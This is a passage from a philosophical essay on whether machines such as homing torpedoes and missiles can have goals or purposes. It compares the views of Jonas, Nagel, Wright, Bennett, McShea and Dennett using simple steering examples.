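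Edwin Holt imagined a creature that needs two fins to swim towards the light. Neither fin swims towards the light on its own, and neither gives the rest of the animal that ability. Holt claimed only that the organised whole can do things that its parts cannot do alone. Nahas notes that he was careful not to claim that the whole is more than its parts "thus organized". Holt was not writing about torpedoes, but his point applies to the replacement step, because a list of parts without purposes does not show that the assembled torpedo lacks one.

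The same reasoning would also imply that people have no purposes. No single neuron in the commander's brain wants to sink a ship. Each neuron responds to signals from other neurons, much as a sensor responds to signals from outside. If a whole can have a purpose only when one of its parts does, the commander has no purpose for the torpedo to serve. Jonas did not accept this conclusion. One could reply that the commander has a soul or a self in addition to his neurons, but the replacement story contains no argument for that.

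So the replacement step assumes, but does not show, that the torpedo lacks a purpose. The conclusion may still be true, but Jonas has to say what commanders have that torpedoes don't, since both consist of parts without purposes.

### Only living things have needs

Jonas's answer was that an animal has needs. It dies if it goes too long without taking in matter and energy from its surroundings, whereas a torpedo can lie switched off on a rack for a year and still be a torpedo. In a 1968 essay that Nahas quotes, Jonas wrote that "'To be' is the organism's intrinsic goal", and that teleology enters where a thing continues to exist only because of something it does.

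On this account, the commander has purposes because he is a living whole that has to keep itself going, and it doesn't matter that no neuron wants what he wants. But if need is what matters, the pilot and his replacement were never the main part of the argument, and Jonas could have said from the start that the torpedo has no needs.

Failure also depends on need. For Jonas, the 1943 comparison between an overcorrecting machine and the patient with purpose tremor leaves out that the patient wanted a drink and did not get one. A missile that overcorrects and misses moves in the same way, but the miss is a failure only for the crew, who wanted a hit. The missile is no worse off for missing, since a hit would have destroyed it.

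The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem, another critic whom Nahas discusses, made a similar point about illness. He thought that illness exists because people feel sick, not because doctors compare them with an average. So he held that only living things can be normal or pathological. We can call a machine defective only by the standard of what someone wanted it for.

Cyberneticians did try to bring survival into their machines. In 1952 the British cybernetician Ross Ashby described the organism as a mechanism whose basic task is "keeping itself alive", and compared this to keeping the dials on a ship within certain limits. Nahas objects that a ship's existence does not depend on its dials in the way that an animal's depends on its temperature or blood pressure. This seems a little harsh, since some readings do indicate that a ship may sink. But unlike an animal, a ship can sit in harbour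 for years with all its readings outside their limits.

The argument from need also has limits. Needing food does not by itself explain wanting to sink a particular ship, a purpose that a commander may pursue at the cost of his life. Jonas could reply that only a creature with something at stake can come to care about anything else, which is plausible but is a further claim. Jonas also ascribed purposiveness to every living thing, but an amoeba has needs without being committed to a plan, so need cannot be sufficient for intention.

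It is also unclear whether a machine could have needs. An engineer might build a device that would fall apart unless it found fuel and replaced its own worn parts. If need means only that a thing must act to continue existing, this device would have needs, and Jonas would have ruled out torpedoes but not all machines.

But Jonas also wrote that "there is no teleology without inwardness", and he thought that people recognise inwardness in other living things only because they know it in themselves. This requirement might well exclude the self-repairing device. But it also means that purpose can't be established just by watching what a thing does, the only kind of test Rosenblueth and Wiener would accept. Because they and Jonas disagree about what would count as evidence, no further fact about the torpedo's steering could settle the matter between them.

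### Nahas: no purpose without an agent

Nahas defends the core of Jonas's position but relies less on inwardness. He argues that every goal must belong to something, which he calls an agent. His main argument concerns extrinsic purpose, which a thing has only because someone made it or uses it for an end. A knife is for cutting because people want to cut things. Extrinsic purpose therefore depends on something that already has purposes, so it can't be the only kind of purpose.

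The argument works under that definition, because if a torpedo's purpose is extrinsic, the torpedo must serve some agent's purpose. But Rosenblueth and Wiener would reject the premise, since they called the torpedo's purpose intrinsic and found it in the torpedo's own corrections. To answer them, Nahas has to show that they were using the word for something else.

Nahas argues that people explain each other's behaviour by purposes every day, and that a scientific account of purpose should make sense of this practice. Scientists may revise the concept, but anyone who discards its core must justify doing so. For Nahas, that core includes an agent who has the goal and benefits when it is met. An account without such an agent either changes the subject or eliminates purpose, whatever the result is called. His demand for a justification is reasonable, although a cybernetician could reply that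 a simpler concept covering both cats and torpedoes is worth some loss of everyday meaning.

The argument then depends mostly on what counts as an agent. Nahas proposes that agents are systems that pursue a way of life, meaning that their many activities fit together over a whole life cycle. A homing missile has one activity and no life cycle, so it is not an agent by this definition. The proposal would explain why a cat's chase belongs to the cat, since the chase fits with the cat's eating, resting and raising kittens. It is less clear why an isolated activity could not have a more modest kind of goal.

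Nahas also argues that one can't make sense of a machine's purpose without first understanding the agents who use it, whereas the cyberneticians used machines to explain purpose in animals. He follows Canguilhem, who pointed out that early machines such as pulleys needed someone to work them, so everyone could see that they were extensions of the human body. Machines with their own store of energy made this easier to forget. Canguilhem wrote that a self-regulating machine "displaces the relationship of man to machine but does not alter its sense".

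A homing torpedo fits this description well. No pilot steers it, but people still decided what its rudder was for. Later philosophers similarly asked whether a machine's signals mean anything except through the people who use them.

### What the commander's purpose explains

The commander's purpose explains why the torpedo was launched and why it is following this ship and not the one behind it. It also explains why a hit counts as success even though it destroys the torpedo. And it supplies what Taylor said was missing from the corrections alone, because the commander wants the ship destroyed and not merely touched.

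His purpose has much less to do with the steering. Suppose he learns a minute after the launch that the ship is carrying prisoners, and wishes he had never fired. If he can't call the torpedo back, it will still turn with the ship as before.

If a crewman leans on a switch and launches a torpedo by mistake, it may follow a friendly ship that nobody wished to harm. No operator has the purpose of hitting that ship, so the torpedo cannot be carrying out such a purpose, yet it behaves just as it would in an attack. Jonas could reply that the designers wanted a torpedo that would follow whatever ship its sensor picked up. That is true and explains why the torpedo has a steering mechanism, but the designers had no view about this ship and may have died years ago. Explaining why the torpedo has just turned left, or predicting whether it will turn again, requires examining how its steering responds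 to the ship.

Nahas concedes that Jonas and the other critics from this tradition did little to clarify how explanation by purposes relates to explanation by causes. They argue about who has the goal, and say it is never the torpedo. Even if they are right, the people aboard the friendly ship still need to predict how the torpedo will respond to the ship's next turn, and knowing the purposes of the crewman who leaned on the switch would not help them.

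## 1953 to 1976: when naming a goal explains behaviour

The people aboard the friendly ship can predict the torpedo fairly well by assuming that its goal is to reach them. From the 1950s to the 1970s, several philosophers tried to work out when such a goal also explains what a thing does. *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976) notes that most of them, including R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, tried to replace talk of goals with terms that mention no goals. It lists Charles Taylor and Larry Wright as exceptions. (Charles Taylor is not the Richard Taylor who criticised the 1943 paper.)

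### Many routes to one end

Braithwaite's test for goal-directed behaviour was plasticity, the ability to reach the same end by different routes in different circumstances. *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, by Kodaj, cites a 1947 version of the idea, which Braithwaite developed in his 1953 book *Scientific Explanation*. A shell fired at a ship has only one path, and if the ship had been 200 metres further on, the same shot would have missed. A homing missile can set off 20 degrees to the left or right of the ship and still reach it.

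Animals often vary their movements as well as their routes. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* repeats Gerd Sommerhoff's observation that a rat that has learned to walk through a maze to food will swim to it if the maze is flooded. A missile also takes different routes, so plasticity alone does not distinguish it from the rat. But the missile follows every route in the same way, by turning towards the signal.

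Braithwaite also thought that whether a goal is worth mentioning depends on how one knows the range of circumstances in which it will be reached. An engineer who has worked out this range from the steering mechanism could have predicted that the torpedo would hit the ship without mentioning a goal. A captain who has only watched other torpedoes follow other ships cannot reason from the mechanism, so the goal is much more useful to him.

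Nagel combined plasticity with persistence. A system is persistent if it adjusts when something threatens to push it off course. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes Nagel's standard example, the body's control of the water in the blood. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, and both change their rates whenever the blood's water content moves much above or below 90 per cent.

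### The marble again

A marble that rolls back to the bottom of its bowl is also plastic and persistent. Nagel conceded that if these two properties were enough for having a goal, nearly every process would have one and the concept would be superfluous.

One response is that a marble has a goal only if somebody takes an interest in where it ends up. Bedau rejects this because there are probably undiscovered forms of life whose goals nobody has taken an interest in, and because caring about a marble doesn't give it a goal.

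Nagel himself responded by requiring that the variables involved could have varied independently. Let b be the direction of the ship from the missile and h the missile's heading, both in degrees. The missile is on target when h = b. With the steering disconnected, b = 10 is compatible with h = 10, 90 or 200, and reconnecting it makes h follow b. The marble fails the requirement because its distance from the bottom of the bowl, together with the bowl's shape and the laws of nature, fixes the force pushing it back. Nagel's example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms.

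It is difficult to state this condition so that it excludes the right things. Bedau tries several versions:

- If the condition requires only two independent influences, a pendulum on a rubber band passes, because gravity acts on it and the temperature changes the length of the band.
- If it requires two independent *restoring* forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath passes. A missile that corrects its course with a single rudder would apparently fail.
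- If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the kidneys and muscles fail, since each responds only to the blood.
- If the disturbing and restoring forces must be independent of each other, most genuine cases fail, because in those cases the system keeps the two in balance.

Nagel's final version allows for a balance that the system itself brings about. The missile and the governor then count as goal-directed, but Bedau argues that the marble in the bowl does too, because slicing the sides off the bowl destroys the balance of forces, just as unhitching the governor does.

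The two cases are not quite alike, because an unhitched governor still has arms that can spread and its engine still runs, whereas a marble on a flat plate has nothing left to push it back. So Nagel may have found a real difference in how missiles and marbles are built, but it isn't obvious why a link that someone can disconnect should give a thing a goal.

Bedau thinks the whole approach fails because it tries to define goals without mentioning value. A faulty torpedo illustrates the problem. Suppose its depth gauge reads wrongly, so it runs five metres too deep and passes under every ship. Whenever a current lifts it, it goes back down. By the tests of plasticity and persistence, its goal is to run at that depth. Its crew would say it is meant to run higher and has a bad gauge, but they are relying on what they wanted from it.

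### Is feedback a clear enough idea?

Wimsatt (1970) questioned the concept of feedback itself in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*. He observed that both the defenders of the 1943 paper and critics such as Richard Taylor had largely accepted it on intuitive grounds. The critics had mainly objected to ignoring what was inside the machine and to calling its behaviour "teleological".

The marble shows why intuition isn't enough. In a shallow bowl of syrup it creeps towards the bottom, covering roughly the same fraction of the remaining distance each second. Its motion therefore follows the rule

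new distance = (1 − k) × old distance,

which has the same form as the rule for a missile correcting its heading. One can even describe a loop, since the marble's distance from the bottom affects the force on it and the force changes the distance. If feedback means only a loop or an equation of this kind, defining goals by feedback does not exclude the marble. The 1943 requirement that an object supply its own energy would exclude it, but it is hard to see why the source of the energy should matter so much.

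*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes a different objection, from the biologist Ernst Mayr. Mayr thought that a process is goal-directed because an evolved program, mainly in the genes, starts it and guides it to an endpoint. In his view, feedback often makes such a process more precise but does not make it goal-directed. Nagel replied that the knee reflex is programmed but has no goal. He added that people cannot see the program, so they must be using something else to judge whether a process is goal-directed.

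Okasha finds this last point unconvincing, because how people recognise a goal is a separate matter from what it is to have one. The same distinction applies to the missile. A captain can judge its goal only from its behaviour, but having a goal may involve more than behaviour.

### Missing ships and ringing hulls

In 1959 Israel Scheffler raised two difficulties for attempts to define goals by feedback or plasticity. One is that the goal may not exist. Suppose a torpedo picks up a stray echo and steers for it as if it came from a ship. Its corrections look just like those of a torpedo following a real ship. But the 1943 paper's definition requires signals from the goal, and here there is no ship to send them. Plasticity, the ability to reach the goal by many routes, is also missing, because no route leads to a ship.

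When no ship is there, we can still call hitting a ship the torpedo's goal, because it would have hit a ship if there had been one. But it would also have hit a barge or a rock that returned the same echo, so this reasoning doesn't show which of these was its goal.

Scheffler's other difficulty is that one piece of behaviour can fit several goals equally well. Experiments can rule out some of them. If a quiet ship tows a noisy float and the torpedo goes for the float, it was following the noise and not the ship. But suppose every torpedo that strikes a hull also makes it ring. Then every route to striking the hull is also a route to making it ring, and the torpedo corrects for the same disturbances on the way. No manoeuvre by the ship can separate the two results, yet nobody thinks the torpedo's goal is to make the hull ring.

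Braithwaite's plasticity and Nagel's persistence can account for a missile seeking a ship that isn't there, if they include what would have happened had the ship been present. But neither criterion determines whether the missile's goal is to hit the ship or to make its hull ring, because the same impact does both. Animals raise the same problem, since a cat that catches a mouse also reduces the number of mice.

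### Because the goal requires it

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), Charles Taylor proposed that a goal explains behaviour if the behaviour occurs because the current state of the system and its surroundings makes it necessary for the goal. The goal appears in the law that governs the behaviour, but the cause need not lie in the future, because whether the goal now requires a left turn is a fact about the present.

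Bennett, whose definition of a goal builds on Taylor's, points out that no animal fits such a law exactly. He could arrange for an animal to get food only if it lies down and stands up three times in quick succession. The animal won't do this unless it has information that this will get it food. So the law should say that the animal does whatever, according to its information, will lead to the goal. Bennett calls having such information "registration", a broader notion than belief.

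Registration explains how a missile can seek a ship that isn't there, because a system can register something false. But it doesn't settle whether the missile's goal is to hit the hull or to make it ring, because the ringing requires everything that a hit requires.

It is also doubtful that the missile turns because a hit requires it. Suppose there is a sandbank between the torpedo and the ship. The torpedo would have to go round it to hit the ship, but it turns straight towards the noise and runs aground. If turning towards noise is its only steering rule, it would run aground even if its sensor detected the sandbank, because the rule doesn't cover going round sandbanks. A dog that sees a fence between itself and a rabbit, by contrast, will often look for a gap. The torpedo responds to where the noise is coming from, and in open water this happens to match what a hit requires.

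### Because it tends to work

According to Wright, a thing performs behaviour B for the sake of goal G if B tends to bring about G and B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G.

The word "tends" solves the problem of the missing ship, because turning towards a signal tends to produce hits even if there is no ship to hit this time. The word "because" may solve the problem of the ringing hull. The engineers chose the steering rule because it leads to contact with ships, and they would have chosen it even if hulls never rang.

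If "because" refers to the causes of this turn, the missile seems to pass the test, but the marble passes too. The ship's position on the left makes a left turn likely to lead to a hit, and it also causes the turn. In the same way, the slope of the bowl makes rolling lead to the bottom, and it also makes the marble roll.

If "because" refers to the history of the steering rule, the missile, unlike the marble, meets the condition, since engineers kept a rule that produced hits. This reading is more promising, but the engineers' choice still does not explain this particular turn. Jonas could also accept this reading and still say that the purpose did not belong to the missile.

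Wright also distinguished a behaviour's goal from its function. His example, as Okasha describes it, was plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. Wright thought their goal is to keep the light around them constant, which an experimenter can confirm with artificial lamps, while the function of the behaviour is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the function is more likely to be avoiding predators, but he agrees that goal and function can differ.

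This helps with Richard Taylor's complaint that nobody can tell from a torpedo's corrections that it is meant to destroy the ship. "It is following the noise" and "it is for sinking ships" can both be true, but they need different evidence. An observer can test the first by moving the source of the noise, but has to ask why anyone built the torpedo to test the second.

### Because of something like a desire

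Andrew Woodfield argued in 1976 that the core idea of having a goal is wanting something. He also allowed a broader concept which, in Okasha's summary, covers any process produced by an inner state sufficiently like wanting.

Explaining behaviour by desires avoids both of Scheffler's difficulties. A captain can want to find a ship that sank last week, and he can want to strike a hull without wanting to hear it ring. Such an explanation also doesn't require a future event to cause a present one, because the desire exists before the action.

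Nagel objected that Woodfield's account could not cover a tadpole's growth into a frog. The inner state that directs this growth is perhaps a complex arrangement of genetic material, and he saw no useful sense in which it resembles a desire. Okasha thinks this objection is strong, but that Woodfield may still be right about the broader claim that people who attribute goals to organisms are partly treating them as if they were human.

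The missile is a hard case for Woodfield too. A thermostat has a setting, which is a little like wanting a certain temperature. If anything in the missile's steering resembles a desire, it is a desire for the signal to be straight ahead, and nothing in it corresponds to wanting to sink a ship. So Woodfield's account avoids Scheffler's difficulties only for things that have desires or something close to them, and it is doubtful that the missile does.

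### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett asked why anyone should cite beliefs and goals if chemistry can explain each of an animal's movements more precisely. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) considers several answers. Nobody now accepts the answer that some movements have no chemical explanation. Another answer is that people are free to talk however they like, but then they could attribute beliefs to anything. A third is that goals are a stopgap for people who don't know the chemistry, which is roughly the position of Braithwaite's captain.

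Bennett thought there was a better justification, which he called the unity condition. He had first proposed it in his 1976 book *Linguistic Behaviour*. A system genuinely has beliefs and goals only if some class of its inputs and outputs meets both of these requirements:

1. A single account covers the whole class, and it involves one kind of goal, G. On each occasion the system acted as it did because it thought that this was the way to get G.
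2. No single mechanistic generalisation covers the same class.

A mechanistic generalisation links one sensory kind of input to one motor kind of output. A particular smell is a sensory kind because one can describe it without mentioning what it is evidence for, and a particular muscle movement is a motor kind because one can describe it without mentioning what it achieves. Two inputs, or two outputs, belong to the same kind if they differ only in the values of a few parameters.

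An animal looking for food responds to many different sights, sounds and smells, and it runs, climbs, digs or keeps still. The inputs are alike only in being evidence that something the animal can do will get it food, and the movements only in being likely to get it food. Anyone who ignores the goal will miss this pattern and so have no basis for predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow."

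A thermostat fails the second requirement because the rule for its switch links one kind of input, the temperature, to one kind of output, not because it is a machine. Bennett's condition also excludes an animal that always waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth when it detects a certain chemical in the water.

Donald Davidson took Bennett to mean that a creature could lose its beliefs when scientists discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that the condition depends on whether such a mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows about it. Here he differs from Braithwaite. A captain who doesn't know the steering rule may have to think in terms of the missile's goal, but his ignorance can't give the missile beliefs and desires.

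Christopher Peacocke objected that on this view a creature with only one way of catching flies would not really be trying to catch them. Bennett accepted this for a creature that makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus. He imagined people learning that a simple mechanism controls a chameleon's tongue and that the fly's position sets the direction of the strike. He expected them to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" That seems likely, but they could be disappointed that the chameleon is so simple rather than judging that it never wanted the fly.

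### One steering rule

A homing missile with one steering rule closely resembles this chameleon. Its input is the direction of a signal, its output is a turn, and one line covers every case:

turn = k × error.

A turn of 5 degrees to the left and a turn of 20 degrees to the right differ only in the value of a parameter, though they may look like different tactics. The missile therefore fails Bennett's unity condition, which depends on the number of different kinds of link between input and output. The number of routes the missile can take to the ship is a measure of its plasticity and doesn't affect this result.

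Bennett goes further and says that an account of the thermostat in terms of beliefs and desires is false, not just unnecessary. This needs a further premise, because a redundant description can still be true. For example, after saying that a square has four straight sides, it is redundant but true to add that it has four corners. Bennett's premise is that belief and desire are explanatory concepts, so a thing has beliefs and desires only if they help explain what it does. Someone who rejects this premise can agree that the steering rule is the better explanation and still think that the missile has a goal in some weaker sense, such as Nagel's.

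The missile's simplicity also makes it hard to say when it has made a mistake. Bennett describes an animal that catches flies but sometimes snaps at a piece of bark blowing past. It may mistake the bark for a fly, or its goal may be to catch anything small and dark. If the animal also catches flies in other ways and ignores every other chance to eat bark, that is evidence that it wanted a fly.

Suppose a missile follows a decoy. It does nothing else involving ships or decoys, so no other behaviour could show whether it mistook the decoy for a ship or simply followed a signal. The crew will call it a mistake because they wanted to hit the ship.

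A more complicated weapon, one that can follow a ship by several kinds of signal, search again when it loses contact, and go round obstacles, might better meet Bennett's condition for explaining behaviour by a goal. No single link between one kind of input and one kind of output would cover all this behaviour, but "it does what will get it to the ship" might. Bennett treats the condition as a matter of degree, with intermediate cases in which talk of beliefs and goals is "permissible but not very good".

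Bennett later saw that a variety of mechanisms is not enough, because they might all lead to the goal only by coincidence. In his example, Joe hates about forty cities. These happen to be all the cities he knows that elect their councils by ward, but he hates each for a separate reason. Learning that another city has wards gives no reason to expect that Joe will hate it. Similarly, if a system has many mechanisms that lead to G only by chance, its past behaviour gives no reason to expect it to pursue G in a new way.

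Learning can rule out such a coincidence, and so can evolution if the mechanisms survived because they led to G. Bennett says that a designer can do the same by including the mechanisms *in order that* the thing should get G. The complicated weapon meets this requirement. A captain who has seen it deal with two of his tricks has some reason to expect that its engineers prepared it for a third. The engineers' purpose helps to justify explaining the weapon's behaviour by its own goal, so the two explanations are compatible.

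### Direction from outside

The biologist Daniel McShea looks for the goal in a system's surroundings, whereas the accounts above look in its behaviour, internal states or history. McShea (2012) argues in *Upper-directed systems* that organisms, thermostats and torpedoes share one organisation, in which an entity moves within a larger structure that directs it. For a torpedo that homes on sound, this structure is the "field" of sound spreading out from the ship. The sound guides the torpedo wherever it starts and whatever knocks it off course, which would explain both its plasticity and its persistence.

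In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) use this idea to reject Aristotle's division between artefacts, which get their ends from outside, and living things, which have ends of their own. They think all goal-directed things get their direction from outside.

The main examples in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) are animals. Sea turtles follow the earth's magnetic field to the beach where they hatched. Dung beetles roll their dung away from the pile in a straight line at night. When researchers fitted some beetles with shields that blocked their view of the sky, those beetles became disoriented, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to a straight path. Babcock and McShea conclude that an explanation based only on a beetle's nerves and muscles leaves out what guides it.

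That is true, but a mechanistic explanation can include causes outside the beetle or the missile. The mechanistic explanation of the missile's left turn already starts with the ship.

Babcock and McShea accept that internal mechanisms are necessary, but their claim that "it is always and only the field that directs" seems too strong. If two torpedoes are in the same field of sound, but one steers with k = 0.5 and the other with k = −0.5, the first homes in on the ship and the second turns away from it. The sound carries information about where the ship is, but whether a torpedo approaches or avoids the ship depends on its steering rule.

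The field account handles the missing ship well, since an echo can guide a torpedo whether or not there is a ship. But the account applies very widely. Babcock and McShea accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed to a minimal degree, and they count social conditions and even a person's wants as fields. They reply that the concept of a mechanism is just as permissive. They may be right, but then we learn little about whether a torpedo is more like a turtle or a ball by calling it goal-directed in their sense.

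### The criteria compared

The missile in this table has a single steering rule, and the animal looks for food in many different ways.

| Criterion | Unguided shell | Homing missile | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many routes to one end (Braithwaite) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Persistence, with variables that could vary independently (Nagel) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Acts because the goal requires it (Charles Taylor) | Fails | Doubtful; it turns towards the signal even when a hit requires something else | Passes, as far as it registers what the goal requires |
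| Acts because doing so tends to produce the goal (Wright) | Fails, though the gunner who fires it passes | Passes, if the engineers' reasons for choosing the steering rule count | Passes, through evolution or learning |
| Has a desire or something like one (Woodfield) | Fails | Doubtful; at most a "desire" for the signal to be straight ahead | Passes, if it has wants or something close to them |
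| The goal unites behaviour that no single mechanism unites (Bennett) | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| A larger field directs it (McShea) | Fails for the ship; gravity directs it only to the ground or sea | Passes | Passes |

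## 1971 to 1987: Dennett's three stances

Braithwaite, Nagel, Bennett and the others looked for a property that a thing must have before anyone can credit it with a goal. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Daniel Dennett instead held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain or predict its behaviour. He developed the idea in later papers and in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*.

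### The chess computer

Dennett's example is a person playing chess against a computer and wondering what it will do next.

A player who knows the computer's program can predict its move by following the instructions. The player is then taking the design stance, which means dividing a system into parts with functions and assuming that each part will do its job. The parts can be large, such as components that generate and test strategies, or small, such as transistors and switches. People take the same stance when they expect a typewriter's bell to ring near the margin or a match to light when they strike it.

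Someone taking the physical stance predicts what this particular machine will do from its actual state and the laws of nature. In principle, they could trace the energy from the player's keystrokes through the whole computer until it printed a reply, but there are far too many variables to do this in practice. People therefore mostly keep the physical stance for breakdowns with an obvious cause, as in Dennett's example, "It won't work with all that flood water in it."

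Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program. A player's best hope was to take the intentional stance, which meant working out the best move for the computer and expecting it to make that move.

For Dennett, the decision to adopt the intentional stance is "pragmatic, and is not intrinsically right or wrong". One person can treat a chess-playing computer as an agent while playing against it, as a design while improving it, and as a physical object while repairing it, whether or not the computer is conscious. If someone objects to the word "belief", Dennett is willing to substitute "belief-analogue", because the predictions are the same.

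Bennett, who considered himself an ally of Dennett, thought Dennett's talk of free choice made him sound like more of a "libertine" about belief than he was. He wanted Dennett to drop the word "stance" and adopt a condition like his own, that a goal must unify behaviour that no single mechanism unifies.

### The best move, given what?

The design stance assumes that nothing has broken. The intentional stance also assumes that the design is good, so its predictions can be wrong even when every part is working. For example, a chess program may have a weakness that nobody could discover by thinking about good chess.

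"Rational" has a thin meaning here. In *Intentional Systems* it means only that the design is optimal relative to three things:

- goals, such as checkmate, winning pieces and defence, each with some weight;
- constraints, such as the rules of chess and the starting position;
- information, including misinformation, about the present state of affairs.

The information can include facts about the opponent. If the computer has information that its opponent cannot see four moves ahead, its best move may be a trap pointless against a better player.

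A prediction of this kind can be wrong even if the computer plays perfectly. The player may be mistaken about the computer's goals or information, or there may be no single best move. The computer may also be better than the player at finding the best move. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves by looking for the best one, but can still predict who will win.

When a prediction about a person fails, people usually look first for something the person did not know or want. They say that he can't have heard, or that he doesn't speak English. Only after repeated failures do they doubt that he is rational. Dennett accepts this order of revision but recognises that each exception makes the next prediction harder to work out. Someone who has to make enough exceptions ends up predicting from the design stance.

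### From beliefs and desires to a prediction

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the intentional stance as a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will do what furthers its goals in the light of its beliefs.

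The working rule for beliefs is to ascribe to a thing all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. Someone in a crowded room could work out the ratio of people in glasses to people in trousers, but normally has no interest in it and so no belief about it. Ascribing a false belief requires a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the next barstool also believes, correctly, that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

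When people attribute desires to something, they start with familiar ones, such as survival, food and comfort, and again need a special explanation for any strange ones. They first assume that it is perfectly rational, then lower that estimate as they learn more.

One worry about ascribing beliefs and desires together is that the evidence for each depends on what we assume about the other. If a man stands under a tree, that suggests he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. It also suggests that he wants to stay dry, but only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Likewise, a missile's left turn fits a desire to reach the ship and a belief that it is on the left, but also a desire to avoid the ship and a belief that it is on the right.

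Dennett avoids the circularity by requiring that beliefs be mostly true. If the ship is on the left and the sensor is working, the missile ought to "believe" that the ship is on the left, and then only a desire to reach the ship fits its turn to the left. The argument depends on the sensor working, which is an assumption about the missile's design.

Predicting from the intentional stance often narrows the possibilities without picking one. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering. Nobody can predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but people may be very confident that he will side with the unions against his party. Dennett counts this lack of detail as a strength, because people can predict what someone will do much further ahead when they don't need to know how he will do it.

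### The same turn from three stances

Neither *Intentional Systems* nor *True Believers* discusses a missile. The nearest case is a remote-controlled space probe. Dennett says even the cleverest engineers can hardly think about the probe without describing it as trying, wanting and believing. Working through a missile's turn therefore applies his stances to an example that is not his own.

Suppose the ship is 20 degrees to the left of the missile's heading and the missile removes half of the error at each step, so k = 0.5.

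Predicting a single turn from the physical stance takes a great deal of work. An engineer would start with the signal reaching the sensor, the currents it produces, the position of the fins, the pressure on them and the missile's mass and speed. If one fin is stiff, the calculation includes the stiffness, and the answer might be a turn of 9.6 degrees.

From the design stance, the engineer needs only the steering rule, turn = k × error, to predict that the missile will turn 10 degrees left, then 5, then 2.5. The calculation leaves out the stiff fin, so the prediction is slightly wrong.

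Someone taking the intentional stance treats the missile as wanting to reach the ship and believing that the ship is to the left, and so predicts that it will turn left. It is harder to predict how far. An agent that wants to reach a ship and knows it is 20 degrees to the left has no obvious reason to turn only 10. It might turn the full 20, or further if it could tell that the ship was still moving left. One can explain the smaller turn by supposing that the missile is careful not to overshoot, but probably only after watching it turn 10 degrees or looking up the rule.

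The stances come apart more clearly when something is wrong.

| Situation | Physical stance | Design stance | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works, k = 0.5 | About 10 degrees left | 10 degrees left | Left, by an uncertain amount |
| The fins have jammed in the straight-ahead position | Straight on | Wrongly predicts 10 degrees left | Wrongly predicts a left turn |
| Engineers mistakenly chose k = 2.5 | About 50 degrees left, then 75 right, and so on | 50 degrees left, then 75 right, and so on | Wrongly predicts that the missile will settle on the ship |
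| A rock lies between the missile and the ship | It hits the rock | It hits the rock | Wrongly predicts that it will go round, if the sensor detects the rock |

The jammed fins are a breakdown, so the two predictions that rely on working parts are wrong. With k = 2.5, every part does what its designers specified, and anyone who knows the rule can predict the wild swings. The only false assumption is that the design is good.

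Failing to avoid the rock is not the best move, though the missile's design may work perfectly well in open water. Someone using the intentional stance can allow for this failure by supposing that the missile doesn't know rocks are solid, for the 10-degree turn by supposing that it is cautious, and for the swings by supposing that it is reckless. With a chess computer or a person, there would still be plenty left to predict after corrections like these. With this missile, the supposed agent soon becomes one that only turns by a fixed fraction towards a signal, so describing it just restates the steering rule.

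### Was it fooled?

Now suppose the missile follows the strongest signal it receives, and the ship releases a decoy to its right that gives off a stronger signal of the same kind. The missile turns right. An officer on the ship says, "It was fooled." An engineer says, "Its sensor responds to this signal." Both expect the missile to head for the decoy and follow it if it drifts.

Dennett would allow the officer's description up to a point. People still ascribe beliefs to a mouse after tricking it into a stupid one, but they grow more hesitant as behaviour becomes less adaptable. A newly hatched duckling follows the first moving thing it sees, and people who say it "believes" this is its mother heavily stress the quotation marks.

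The missile seems closer to the duckling. A mouse that finds no cheese may look somewhere else, but a missile that passes through a decoy without exploding will turn back towards it whenever it picks up the signal again, for as long as its fuel lasts. An officer who takes the word "fooled" seriously may expect the missile to be warier of a second decoy, because a rational agent learns from a mistake, but the engineer will not. The two descriptions therefore lead to the same prediction about the first decoy, but the officer's can lead to a wrong one about the second.

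The officer's description also fits poorly with the account of false belief in *True Believers*. A sailor who mistakes a decoy for a ship has true beliefs that misled him, for instance that his instruments show a strong signal and that ships usually give off such signals. The missile has at most a counterpart of the belief about the signal, and nothing in it corresponds to a belief about what ships are like.

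The forecast does not require an intention either. Suppose the stronger signal comes from a second real ship. An officer committed to sinking the first ship would not normally abandon it just because another gave off a stronger signal, but the missile changes course at once. A "desire" to reach the strongest source is enough to predict this, and there is no sign of a commitment to either ship.

### The engineer and the pilot

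By Braithwaite's reasoning, an engineer who knows the steering rule can predict what the missile will do without mentioning a goal, so saying "it was fooled" doesn't help her predict it. Dennett similarly concedes that treating a thermostat as an agent is "a handy and largely innocuous crutch" for people with little mechanical aptitude, and that engineers can understand how it works without this help.

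If the pilot of an aircraft with a homing missile behind it doesn't know the rule that steers it, a record of the missile's past movements will not help him much. Four left turns are no reason to expect a fifth when he is about to turn right. If he assumes that the missile is trying to hit him, he will expect it to turn right as well.

*Intentional Systems* makes this point with a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose. If an experimenter moves the bar an inch further away, a law about the mouse's bodily movements would predict that it takes four steps and jabs at empty air, but everyone expects it to take a fifth step.

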